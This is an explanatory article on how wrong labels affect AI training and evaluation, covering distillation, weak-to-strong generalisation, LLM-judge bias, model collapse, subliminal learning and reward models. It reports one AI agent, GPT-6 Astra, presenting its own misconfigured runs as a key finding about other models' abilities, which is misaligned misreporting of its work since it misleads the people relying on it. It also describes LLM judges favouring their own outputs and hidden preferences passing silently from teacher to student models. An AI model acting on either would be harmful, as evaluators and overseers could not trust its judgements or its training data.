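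*An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) reports that when 20% of the training labels were wrong, a network predicted the correct label for 96% of the mislabelled cases after five passes through the data. Even with 80% wrong, the figure was 83%. After 200 passes, the networks had memorised 96% to 98% of the wrong labels. Their accuracy on new cases had peaked between the third and sixth pass and then fallen, so stopping early would have produced better models.

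Memorising wrong labels does not always harm a model's performance on new cases. In *Reason to Rote* (2025), language models learned addition from examples that included some wrong answers, such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143. The models first learned to give the correct sum, 5485, even for the mislabelled examples. They later memorised the wrong answers but still solved new problems almost perfectly.

*Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) found that small networks fitted the wrong labels faster than the correct ones early in training, both in arithmetic and on handwritten digits, so developers can't assume that every network will learn the correct labels first. These networks used the whole training set for every weight update, whereas developers usually use a small batch of examples at a time.

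A training penalty can also limit memorisation directly. In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), researchers trained an image classifier on ImageNet with 10% of the labels wrong, adding a penalty based on how well an extra output layer could predict random labels. With the penalty, the classifier memorised fewer wrong labels while still fitting the correct ones, and the gap between its accuracy on training images and on new images narrowed.

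Many methods for cleaning datasets rely on correct labels being easier to learn than wrong ones. They keep the labels on which the model has a low loss and discard or down-weight the rest. This is reasonable when errors are random, but when errors are systematic it can remove correct labels and keep wrong ones. Of 1,000 men who each have an 80% chance of a hard-to-reach tumour, the biopsy would give 168 a positive label and 832 a negative one. The model's score for all of them is 0.168, so its loss is about 1.78 on each positive label and 0.18 on each negative one. Removing the high-loss labels would discard the 168 positives, of which 160 are correct, and keep the 832 negatives, of which 640 are wrong.

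## What happens when an earlier model supplies the labels?

Expert labels are slow and expensive to collect, so developers often have an existing model (the teacher) label the data and then train a new model (the student) on its answers. The teacher labels each case from its features alone, so its mistakes are mostly systematic, and a student can learn to reproduce them. Even so, students in several experiments have become more accurate than their teachers.

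### One operation with several names

In **pseudo-labelling**, a developer trains a teacher model on a small labelled dataset, uses it to label a large unlabelled one, and adds those labels to the training data. In **distillation**, a student model learns to match a teacher's output, often its full set of probabilities rather than just its top answer. The student is usually smaller so that it costs less to run.

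**Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF)** works like RLHF, except that a language model picks the better of two outputs. Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, gives the model written principles. The model first criticises and rewrites its own answers according to the principles, and developers train it on the rewritten versions. A model then uses the principles to choose between pairs of answers, and its choices supply the reward. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, point out that Constitutional AI still starts with a phase of RLHF, so its labels depend indirectly on human ratings.

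In all these methods, the teacher's output becomes the student's recorded label. A student that always matched its teacher would be equally accurate, so it can do better only by disagreeing where the teacher is wrong. Suppose a teacher is right about 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases and the student disagrees with it on 10. The student gets 84 right if the teacher was wrong about 7 of those 10, but only 76 if the teacher was wrong about 3.

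### Scattered mistakes can cancel out

A model can outperform its teachers by learning from many people who make different mistakes. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) showed this with chess in *Transcendence*. They trained small language models to predict the next move in Lichess games, using only the text of the moves and the results. Three models learned from players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500, respectively.

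How well the models played depended on the sampling temperature, which controls how a model picks from its predicted moves. At a temperature of 1, a model plays each move about as often as the players in its training data did. Near 0, it almost always plays the most likely move. At 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500.

Suppose 40% of players find the best move, and the other 60% are spread evenly over six blunders. A model that plays moves in the same proportions will find the best one 40% of the time, but a model that always plays the most common move will find it every time. Zhang and colleagues proved that, in their simplified setting, a model that copies the proportions can never beat the best of its teachers, because its expected result is the average of theirs. Sampling at a low temperature favors the most common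 move, which makes the model's choice something like a majority vote. Like a vote among experts, it fails when the most common answer is wrong. If 45% of players fall into the same trap and 40% find the best move, a model that always plays the most common move will fall into the trap every time.

Lowering the temperature raised the chance of winning against the chess program Stockfish by about 2 percentage points per move on average, with much larger gains in a few positions. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably until they make one serious mistake.

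The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not improve on them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because its training data was less varied. They found less variety in the moves, but could measure variety only in positions that occurred often. They also say that the models' success is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts.

Averaging helps less with a single teacher model, because at low temperature it gives nearly the same answer every time it sees the same case. A student can still benefit if the teacher's mistakes are scattered across similar cases in a pattern the student doesn't learn, because the student will then tend to give all of those cases the label that most of them received.

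### The student may already have the knowledge

A language model learns a lot from ordinary text before anyone gives it labels for a particular task. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether labels from a weaker model could bring out this knowledge. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels, had it label new cases, and fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels. To estimate the best the larger model could do, they separately fine-tuned it on correct labels.

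Their measure of success is the **performance gap recovered (PGR)**:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

If the teacher is 60% accurate, and the larger student model is 70% accurate when trained on the teacher's labels and 80% accurate when trained on correct labels, the PGR is 10/20, or 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and 1 means it does as well as it would have with correct labels.

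On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost nothing with the smallest teachers, but over 40% when teacher and student were closer in size. Students did worst at reward modelling, which meant predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people preferred. They usually recovered only about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%. This task was the closest to how developers train assistants, so success on the other tasks is weak evidence that a capable model will learn what people want from poor ratings.

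The students also copied some of their teachers' errors. They agreed with the teachers' labels more often than those labels were correct, which would be impossible if they agreed only when the teacher was right. Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones. When the teacher was much weaker, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. On the language tasks, stopping when accuracy peaked would have raised the PGR by about 15 percentage points, but finding the peak required correct labels.

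Burns and colleagues then changed the loss to reward the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the teacher's labels. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The change helped less, or did harm, when the two models were similar in size. No method worked on every task. Training a series of progressively larger models, each on labels from the one before, helped with chess puzzles but not with reward modelling.

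These 2023 results depend partly on the students' pretraining text, which came largely from people who could do the tasks. The weak labels therefore only had to indicate which existing ability to use. Burns and colleagues warn that abilities beyond the human level may be harder to bring out this way, because the training text would contain no examples of them. Future models may also be better at imitating human mistakes than these students were at imitating a small model's mistakes.

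Later work, including *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), has kept the basic set-up and made its limits clearer. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that a student's accuracy is limited mainly by the quality of the teacher and by the training objective. The teacher needs to do well on new cases and have realistic confidence, and the student should not train on the teacher's labels for too long. For one type of prediction task, the paper also proves that the student beats its teacher by at least the amount by which they disagree. That guarantee depends on the proof's assumptions, since a student can disagree with a teacher that is right.

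### Keeping only confident labels

Developers can also discard the labels that the teacher is least sure of. Suppose a teacher labels 80% of a dataset correctly. It is confident about 60% of the cases, and labels 95% of those correctly. Training only on the confident cases reduces the share of wrong labels from 20% to 5%.

AlphaFold 2, which predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, was trained this way. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* describes how its developers first trained a network on structures determined by experiment. They used that network to predict structures for about 350,000 other proteins and kept the high-confidence predictions. They then trained the same design from scratch on a mixture of experimental and predicted structures, which made it considerably more accurate.

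The second network could improve by training on its predecessor's predictions partly because the developers made those predictions harder to reproduce. They cropped the proteins and removed some of the related sequences that the network uses as evidence, so the second network had to reach the same predictions from less information. The training data also still included experimental structures, so the second network never depended entirely on predictions.

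The filter can be strict. *NeoaPred*, a system that predicts which fragments of tumour proteins will provoke an immune response, kept only 7,860 (16%) of the 48,930 structures that a model had predicted. The model's confidence had a correlation of 0.72 with a standard measure of its accuracy, so confidence was a useful guide but explained only about half of the variation in accuracy.

Filtering labels by confidence does not remove the teacher's confident mistakes. A model trained on standard prostate biopsies gives a score of only 0.168 to men with an 80% chance of a hard-to-reach tumour. As a teacher, it would label each of them 0 with 83% confidence, so a filter set at 80% would keep all these labels. Among 1,000 such men, the biopsies produced 648 wrong labels. The teacher would produce 800, because it would also label as healthy the 160 men whose cancers the biopsies had found. Passing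 on the score of 0.168 instead of a 0 would at least preserve the information in the original labels.

### Models that favour their own work

A model can also produce wrong labels when it compares its own work with someone else's. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* found that three models from the GPT-4 era favoured their own news summaries most strongly when the alternative was written by a human.

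A preference like this does harm when the human work is better, as it still is on some tasks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

An earlier report on the project, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), shows what the difference in quality could look like. Claude Fable 5.1 designed a cluttered chart, while an Epoch designer given the same task made a clean, simple one. In another task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but set their output limit too low for them to finish, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

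If a developer had a model with this bias choose between its own drafts and better human ones, then trained a student model on those choices, the student could learn to prefer the worse drafts. The damage would be greatest on tasks that people still do better than the model, because the student has the most to learn there. Filtering out low-confidence labels would not remove these errors if the model assigned high confidence to its wrong choices.

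*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied 20 models. Greater capability did not reduce self-preference bias and could make it worse, according to Tech Times' account of the findings in *When AI Grades AI* (2026).

Some of what looks like favouritism may come from a lack of skill. If a model gets a maths problem wrong, it may choose its own wrong answer over a correct one because it can't tell which is right, and it might choose the same answer if another model had written it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) controlled for this by using models of similar ability as a baseline. On a set of maths problems, measured self-preference fell by almost 99% on average. But on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, 7 of the 11 models still showed a significant preference for their own answers.

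The two causes produce the same kind of wrong label but call for different remedies. A second model could correct simple favouritism, though it may share the first one's preferences, and it wouldn't help with a problem that neither model can solve. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) compared four Qwen-based models that handle images and text. In nine of the twelve possible pairings, the judge favoured the other model's output.

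Medicine shows most clearly how hard it is to separate bias from good judgement. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), models ranked medical answers from the exact same model higher than other judges did, even after the researchers adjusted for the order of the answers. But the researchers did not compare the rankings with doctors' opinions, so in some cases a model may have favoured its own answer because it was clinically better.

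### Training on model output again and again

Problems can build up when each model trains on the output of the one before. Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, repeatedly fine-tuned a small language model on text that the previous version had generated. The models got worse over the generations and tended to lose rare content first. The researchers called this model collapse.

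Rare cases can disappear by chance when models learn from earlier models' output. Suppose 1% of patient records mention a certain disease, and a model generates 100 new records, each with a 1% chance of mentioning it. The chance that none of them does is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If that happens, a successor that copies the frequencies in those records will never mention the disease, and neither will any later model that learns only from the successor's output. Larger datasets slow this loss, but each generation still adds some chance error.

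The best reply is that developers can keep the original data. In Shumailov and colleagues' own experiment, performance fell much less when they kept 10% of the original text in every round. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) kept all the earlier data and added each generation's output to it, and their models did not collapse.

The effect is easiest to calculate for a model that fits a straight line. If each generation's data replace the previous generation's, every round adds the same amount of expected squared error, so 100 rounds add 100 times as much as one. If the data accumulate, the newest batch is half the data in the second round, a third in the third, and so on. The squared error added each round falls to a quarter of the first round's, then a ninth, and the total added never exceeds about 1.65 times the first round's.

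Keeping the original labels works well against collapse through chance errors, but it does not correct mistakes in those labels. If the labels came from standard biopsies, they will still be wrong wherever a biopsy missed disease. Developers also have to know which data are original, which becomes difficult when people publish model output without saying so.

### A preference hidden in numbers

A student model can sometimes learn something from its teacher that isn't visible in the labels. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. In a typical experiment, they instructed a teacher model to love cats and then had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed any output that contained something other than numbers and fine-tuned a student on the rest. After fine-tuning, the student was more likely to say "cat" when asked for its favourite animal.

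Cloud and colleagues found the effect when the teacher and student started from the same base model, but not when the base models were different. Schrodi and colleagues later traced it to places in the number lists where the teacher and student would have predicted different text. Leaving those places out of training eliminated the effect. The instruction to love cats had slightly changed which numbers the teacher wrote, and learning to reproduce those changes also shifted the student's preferences.

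*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that subliminal learning is fragile. LoRA fine-tunes a model with less compute by training a small add-on to its weights while leaving the original weights fixed. The student usually acquired the preference most strongly when the add-on's size, called its rank, was in the middle of the range, though the best rank differed from one animal to another. The effect disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned all the weights.

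The effect also depended on the system prompt, the hidden instruction at the start of a conversation. In one experiment, the researchers trained a student based on Qwen with a prompt that described it as ChatGPT. When tested with the same prompt, the student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers about favourite animals, compared with 0.9% when tested with Qwen's usual prompt.

These results make subliminal learning look less like a danger in every model-written dataset, but the paper's title goes a little too far. Cloud and colleagues also reliably found the effect in models they fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI does not disclose its fine-tuning method. The effect's dependence on the prompt is another reason for caution. A developer who tested the wolf-loving student only with Qwen's usual prompt would have found nothing unusual, and reading the training data would not have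 helped because it contained only numbers.

### Tracing a label through several models

Suppose a hospital trains model A on standard biopsy results, model A labels a large set of prostate scans for training model B, and model B labels another set for model C. The records for the last dataset may correctly list model B as the source of every label without showing that the labels go back to a biopsy that misses about half of significant cancers. If another model, D, was also trained on model A's labels, C and D might make the same errors, and a developer could mistake their agreement for independent evidence.

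The history also includes choices that aren't visible in the labels. A user may need to know which base model each teacher started from, what instructions it received, which labels the developer discarded and whether the original data remained in the mixture. In *Synthetic Data and the Shifting Ground of Truth*, Offenhuber (2025) notes that datasets labelled by models are often too large for anyone to check in detail.

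Offenhuber also describes how researchers traditionally justify data by tracing it to its source, but often judge synthetic data by how well a model performs after training on it. That is reasonable if the test labels come from a more reliable source than model A. If A also labelled the test cases, good performance may mean only that the student has learned A's mistakes.

Even a label from a human expert may have come partly from a model. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists in causal inference analyse data with an AI agent and recommend a policy. Several steps required a choice between two defensible options, and the researchers tossed a coin to decide which one the agent would favour. The specialists followed the agent on 86% of the analytical decisions, against 50% expected by chance. When they later explained their choices, only 15% mentioned the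 agent. A dataset of their decisions would list human experts as the source, although the coin tosses had determined most of the answers.

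## How can a model be scored when the answer key has errors?

When some of the labels in a test set are wrong, a model's score can be higher or lower than its true accuracy. If the labelling procedure's error rates are known, a simple correction can sometimes recover the true accuracy, but it fails when the model and the labels tend to be wrong about the same cases.

### Why the best model can get a lower score

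If 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases are labeled correctly, a model that gets every case right will disagree with the 100 wrong labels and score 90%.

A second model is right 95% of the time, whether or not the label is correct. It matches 855 of the 900 correct labels and 5 of the 100 wrong ones, so it scores 86%. The 5 matches occur because, with only two possible answers, a wrong prediction must agree with a wrong label. A third model reproduces every label, including the 100 wrong ones, so it scores 100% but is right only 90% of the time. It ranks first even though it is the least accurate of the three.

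If *a* is the accuracy of the labels and *m* is the accuracy of the model, then:

agreement = *am* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *m*)

The first term covers the cases where both are right, and the second those where both are wrong. Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the errors are independent, meaning that the model is as likely to be right where the label is wrong as where it is correct. A developer who knows *a* can then solve for the model's accuracy:

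*m* = (agreement + *a* − 1) / (2*a* − 1)

For the second model, this gives 0.76/0.8, or 95%. For the third it gives 112.5%, which is impossible, so the errors are not independent. A model that copied only some of the errors could produce a believable but wrong figure.

A model's agreement with the answer key can differ from its true accuracy only on wrongly labelled cases, so the gap between them is never larger than the share of wrong labels. If 10% of the labels are wrong, a model that scores 86% has a true accuracy between 76% and 96%. If a model scores 98% on a key that is 96% accurate, it must have reproduced at least half of the key's errors.

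### Checking only the disagreements

One way to correct the key is to review the cases where the model disagrees with it, but this misses the errors they share. The 95% accurate model disagrees with 140 labels, of which 95 are wrong. If a perfect reviewer settles all 140, the model's score rises from 86% to 95.5%, slightly above its true accuracy, because the review misses the 5 cases where the model and the label are both wrong. The model that copies every label never disagrees with the key, so its score stays at 100%.

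*Correcting disagreements between noisy human-annotated data and predictions*, from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, shows the same effect in a small simulation. Two human coders, each 80% accurate, labelled 100 documents, and a third settled their disagreements. A model slightly worse than the humans had a true sensitivity of 0.77, but only 0.63 when scored against these labels. Substituting the true label wherever the model's prediction and the label disagreed raised the measured sensitivity to 0.79, and having another fallible human review those disagreements instead raised it to 0.80.

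These last differences are too small to mean much in one run with 100 documents. But the bias after a perfect review follows logically, because the review removes every error that counted against the model and none that counted in its favour. A fairer review would also include a random sample of the cases on which the model and the key agree.

### Correcting an LLM judge's pass rate

Epidemiologists face a similar problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. In 1978, Rogan and Gladen published a correction that uses the test's sensitivity and specificity:

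true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / J

This is the formula for learning from wrong labels, applied to a whole group and solved for the true rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to LLM judges. Suppose a judge passes 90% of correct answers and fails 70% of incorrect ones, so J is 0.6. If it passes 60% of a model's answers, the model's true accuracy is (0.6 + 0.7 − 1)/0.6, or 50%. Of every 100 answers, the judge passes 45 of the 50 correct ones and 15 of the 50 incorrect ones, for a total of 60.

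The same judge would pass 84% of the answers from a model that was 90% accurate. It therefore scores the weaker model too high and the stronger one too low, which shrinks the gap between them from 40 points to 24. In general, if a judge has the same error rates for both models, the gap between their scores is J times the gap between their accuracies. This judge's raw scores are too high for any model below 75% accuracy and too low for any model above it.

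Developers rarely know a judge's sensitivity and specificity in advance, so Lee and colleagues estimate them from a calibration set of answers that people have also graded. The judge can grade many more answers cheaply, so the size of the calibration set soon limits the precision of the result. In the example above, with 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers in the calibration set, their formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about 41% to 59%, however many answers the judge grades.

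Lee and colleagues suggest that people first check about ten answers of each kind, then concentrate on the kind that adds more uncertainty. Here that would mean checking more incorrect answers, because the judge is less consistent on those.

The correction still treats human grades as the truth. Lee and colleagues assume that human graders agree or have a rule for settling disputes. If those graders reward a confident tone over correct content, the corrected score will estimate how often they would approve of the model's answers, not how often those answers are right.

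### One calibration for two models

Dividing by J also magnifies errors. If the observed pass rate is off by 3 percentage points, the corrected accuracy is off by 5 points when J is 0.6 and by 30 points when J is 0.1. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) studied this instability and the danger of reusing one calibration for several models.

Reusing calibration data saves human effort. Lee and colleagues show that the correction remains valid when the test answers differ from the calibration answers, as long as the judge's errors depend only on whether an answer is correct. This condition would fail if one model's wrong answers were more persuasive to the judge than another's.

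Suppose the judge fails 70% of model A's wrong answers but only 50% of model B's, and passes 90% of correct answers from either. If A is 60% accurate and B is 50% accurate, the judge passes 66% of A's answers and 70% of B's. A developer who calibrates the judge on A's answers and applies the same correction to both models will estimate A's accuracy correctly at 60% but put B's at 67%. B was already incorrectly ahead in the raw scores, and the correction widens its lead from 4 points to 7.

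Fiedler found this kind of reversal with real models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU multiple-choice test. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, graded answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The benchmark has an answer key, so Fiedler could compare the estimates with the models' measured accuracy. The table gives Gemma 3's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points:

| Subject and judge | True difference | Raw scores | Shared calibration | Separate calibration (PPI++) |
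|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −0.9 |
| Maths, Gemma 4 | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 |
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | +14.9 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | +13.7 |

In biology, Gemma 3 was the better model, but the shared calibration made it appear far worse. The confidence intervals did not reveal the error. For Mistral Large, the interval ran from −49.3 to −19.4, well away from the true value. The judges' J was 0.38 and 0.53 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 and 0.18 on Gemma 3's, so they could barely tell Gemma 3's correct answers from its wrong ones.

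Calibrating the judge separately for each model removed the confident mistake, but the estimates were still unstable. With Mistral Large as the judge, the Rogan-Gladen estimate for biology was −0.2, with an interval from −63.5 to +52.8.

The last column of the table uses a different method, PPI++. It starts with a model's accuracy on the answers that people have checked, then adjusts this figure according to whether the judge passes a larger or smaller share of the unchecked answers than of the checked ones. When the judge is poor, the method gives the adjustment little weight. In biology, it correctly put Gemma 3 ahead but overstated its lead.

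Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, and the difference between the two values with its confidence interval. This would have exposed the problem in biology but not in maths, where the intervals for the difference included zero, yet the shared calibration still produced a confident lead for Qwen when the models were practically tied. A developer comparing two similar models therefore needs separate calibration sets, which doubles the number of answers that people have to check.

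### Two tests and no answer key

All these corrections need some cases with trusted labels. But in 1980, the statisticians Hui and Walter showed that the results of two imperfect tests can sometimes be enough to estimate the error rates of both, even without knowing the truth about any case.

Suppose everyone in a group takes both tests. There are five unknowns: the share of people who have the disease, and the sensitivity and specificity of each test. The results fall into four categories (both positive, only the first positive, only the second positive, both negative). Their shares must add up to 1, so they give only three independent equations, too few to determine five unknowns.

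A second group adds three equations. If the tests have the same error rates in both groups, it adds only one unknown, the share of that group with the disease. There are now six equations and six unknowns. This works only if the disease is more common in one group than in the other, because otherwise the second group's results would repeat the first's. Another solution, with "sick" and "healthy" swapped, also fits the results, but researchers can reject it if they know the tests are better than chance.

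The method also assumes that, among people with the same true status, the two tests err independently. Suppose 1,000 patients at a specialist clinic and 1,000 people in a general screening programme get these results:

| | Both positive | Only test 1 positive | Only test 2 positive | Neither positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | 290 | 90 | 90 | 530 |
| Screening | 66 | 90 | 90 | 754 |

Hui and Walter's method estimates that each test has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9, and that 35% of the clinic's patients and 7% of the people screened have the disease. These figures fit the table exactly. At the clinic, for example, 0.9 × 0.9 of the 350 sick people and 0.1 × 0.1 of the 650 healthy people would test positive on both tests, for a total of 290.

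But another explanation also fits every number in the table. Perhaps 40% of the clinic's patients and 8% of the others are sick, and an eighth of the sick people have a form of the disease that neither test can detect. Those people test positive only as often as healthy people do. Each test's sensitivity is then only 0.8, and the two tests miss many of the same people. If so, the method would overrate the tests and miss an eighth of the cases.

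Adding a third group would not reveal the mistake if the hidden form also made up an eighth of the disease there. Researchers would need a test that works differently and can detect the hidden form. If two tests always make the same errors, they never disagree, and the method estimates both error rates as zero.

### What disagreement can prove

As with pathologists who read the same slides, disagreement between LLM judges sets a minimum error rate even without the right answers. If two judges disagree on 30 of 100 pass-or-fail grades, at least one of them has made 15 or more mistakes, so they can't both be 90% accurate. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) turns this reasoning into an alarm. A program goes through every possible count of items that deserve each grade and checks whether all the judges could meet a chosen standard. If they never could,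 at least one judge must fall short.

The alarm doesn't require the judges to be independent and, when used correctly, never gives a false alarm. But it can't identify the bad judge or detect an error that all the judges share. Two judges who agree on all 100 answers could both be perfect or both be wrong every time. Corrada-Emmanuel acknowledges this limit and adds that a developer can enter an answer key as one more judge. An alarm may then mean that the key is wrong.

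In the paper's example, GPT-4 and a panel of people had compared 25 pairs of chatbot answers, marking A as better, B as better or a tie. Corrada-Emmanuel reports that they disagreed so much that, whatever the correct answers were, they could not both have been right more than half the time on every type of pair.

The published counts don't support this. The two graders agreed on 16 pairs, with 3 for A, 10 for B and 3 ties. Suppose they were right about all 16, and the correct answers for the other nine were 2 A's, 5 B's and 2 ties. Each grader would then have been right on at least 3 of 5 A's, 10 of 15 B's and 3 of 5 ties, so the alarm should not have gone off. Both graders fell short when Corrada-Emmanuel compared them with a majority of human experts, but their disagreement alone could not prove that either had.

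### How many benchmark labels are wrong?

In 2021, Northcutt and colleagues audited ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. They estimated that at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong on average, and at least 6% in ImageNet's validation set. Paid workers confirmed about half of the errors that an algorithm had flagged. The true rate could be higher because the workers never checked the labels that the algorithm had accepted. But Wong and colleagues found that the workers' votes were unreliable, which makes the estimates less certain.

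More recent work suggests that the errors depend heavily on the task. In object detection, a model has to find every object in an image, draw a box around it and name it. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees et al., 2026) relabelled images from four standard datasets. Workers marked every object they could see, and later workers added any that earlier ones had missed. Others drew the boxes, and then at least 11 people chose a category for each object.

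The number of labelled objects rose by 60% in KITTI, a set of street scenes, and by 40% in COCO, a set of everyday scenes, but by only 9% in Pascal VOC and 5% in Cityscapes. Correctly detecting an unlabelled car counts as a false positive, so missing labels can penalise the models that find the most real objects.

Not all of these additions were mistakes in the original labels. KITTI's makers had deliberately marked some regions to be ignored, and COCO's had labelled some crowded objects as groups. Many of the other additions were tiny or partly hidden. When Penquitt and colleagues counted only objects at least 40 pixels high that they could identify with at least 80% confidence, the missing objects came to 2.4% of the original labels in KITTI and 7.3% in COCO. By this stricter count, badly placed boxes were more common than missing ones in every dataset except Cityscapes. Wrong categories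 were rare by either count.

The new labels have errors too. Experts who searched a sample of the images found that the new labels had missed 4% to 12% of visible objects, depending on the dataset, compared with 11% to 42% for the original labels. Penquitt and colleagues also tested software that searches for label errors. Such tools had done well on errors that researchers had added artificially, but they did poorly on the real ones.

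Scores changed when Penquitt and colleagues used the new labels, but the models' ranking stayed largely the same. The agreement formula suggests why. If the models' errors are independent of the label errors and the labels are right more than half the time, wrong labels shrink the differences between scores, but a more accurate model always scores higher.

Label errors can change the ranking of models when some models reproduce more of the errors than others. Northcutt and colleagues found that the image network ResNet-50 beat the smaller ResNet-18 on ImageNet. With corrected labels, ResNet-18 would have scored higher if originally mislabelled images had been just 6% more prevalent in the test. A ranking is therefore most reliable when the gaps between models are large and the models did not learn from labels made in the same way as the test labels.

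### Who decided the correct diagnosis?

In October 2026, *Science* published a Microsoft study of an AI system that diagnoses patients step by step. The system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026). Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports accuracy of 83% for the system and 36% for physicians who could consult reference materials.

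In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, an earlier version of the study, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) scored answers to 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* against the diagnosis published with each case. King and Nori call this diagnosis the "gold-standard outcome" in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*. It is probably more reliable than an ordinary hospital record, because the journal's doctors have examined the case in detail, but it can still be wrong.

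A language model, OpenAI's o3, then graded how well each proposed diagnosis matched the published one, using a five-point scale written by physicians. Scores of 4 or 5, which meant that the patient's treatment would be largely the same, counted as correct. The best version of the diagnostic system also ran on o3, so the scores could have been biased towards answers like o3's own.

Nori and colleagues checked the judge for errors by having Microsoft's own physicians grade 56 diagnoses from the system and 56 from human doctors. The physicians disagreed with the judge on 5 of the 112, and in 4 of those they thought the judge had been too strict. Kappa between the physicians and the judge was 0.70 for the system's diagnoses and 0.87 for the doctors'. Even if all five disagreements had involved the system, correcting them would have changed its score on those 56 cases by at most 9 points.

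The answer key also influenced the evidence. The system and the doctors had to ask for each test result, and a second language model supplied it from the case file. If the published case did not include the test, this model invented a plausible result. It could see the final diagnosis and was instructed to keep invented results consistent with the case. If a published diagnosis was wrong, the invented results would therefore still tend to support it. Physicians who reviewed 508 of the model's replies found that none revealed the diagnosis, but their review could not show what a real test would have found.

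Some of the published cases may also have been in the system's training data. It could then have reproduced the journal's diagnosis, including any mistake in it. Nori and colleagues kept the 56 most recent cases for a final test, partly because many of them were published after the models' training data ended.

Errors in the published diagnoses are very unlikely to explain the whole difference between the system's score and the doctors'. A wrong published diagnosis can make the system's wrong answer count as right and the doctors' right answer count as wrong, so it can shift the difference by at most two cases. If the system and the doctors were equally accurate, a gap of 47 percentage points would require the published diagnosis to be wrong in nearly a quarter of cases, with the system making the same mistake and the doctors answering correctly in each of those cases.

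## What does a reward model learn from human ratings?

A reward model learns to score chatbot answers from thousands of choices in which a rater picked the better of two. It learns whatever makes raters choose one answer over another, including any mistakes they share. A rater may care about accuracy, politeness or length, or may just be tired. This makes it less clear what a rater's choice measures than what a medical diagnosis measures, since everyone agrees that a diagnosis should name the patient's illness, even though it can be wrong.

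### From choices to scores

Most reward models use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer a number, its reward, and assumes that a rater's choice depends on the gap between the two rewards. If *d* is the reward of answer A minus the reward of answer B, then:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*))

This is the logistic function. A gap of 0 gives a 50% chance of choosing A, a gap of 0.5 gives 62%, 1 gives 73% and 2 gives 88%. If A is worse by 0.5, the chance is 38%. Adding 10 to every reward would not change these probabilities, because they depend only on the gaps.

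The reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs one number. During training, it scores both answers in a pair, and the formula converts the difference between the scores into a probability for the answer the rater chose. The loss is the usual negative logarithm of that probability. For example, the loss is 0.47 if the chosen answer scores 0.5 higher than the other, and 0.97 if it scores 0.5 lower.

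If 73 of 100 raters prefer A, the loss for that pair is lowest when A's reward exceeds B's by log(73/27), or about 1. But developers usually collect only one rating per pair, so the network has to learn from what similar pairs have in common. If raters tend to choose longer answers, for example, it will learn to give them higher rewards.

### Random mistakes and shared ones

Suppose answer A is worse than B by 0.5 on the reward scale, so careful raters choose it 38% of the time. A faulty website then reverses 20% of all choices at random. A's share becomes 0.8 × 0.378 + 0.2 × 0.622, or about 43%. The fitted gap shrinks to log(0.427/0.573), or about −0.3, but A still has the lower reward.

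Random errors at this rate preserve the ranking, as they did with the biopsy labels, but they shrink large gaps more than small ones. If 20% of the ratings are reversed, no answer can win more than 80% of its comparisons, so no fitted gap can exceed log 4, or about 1.4, even if the true gap is 5.

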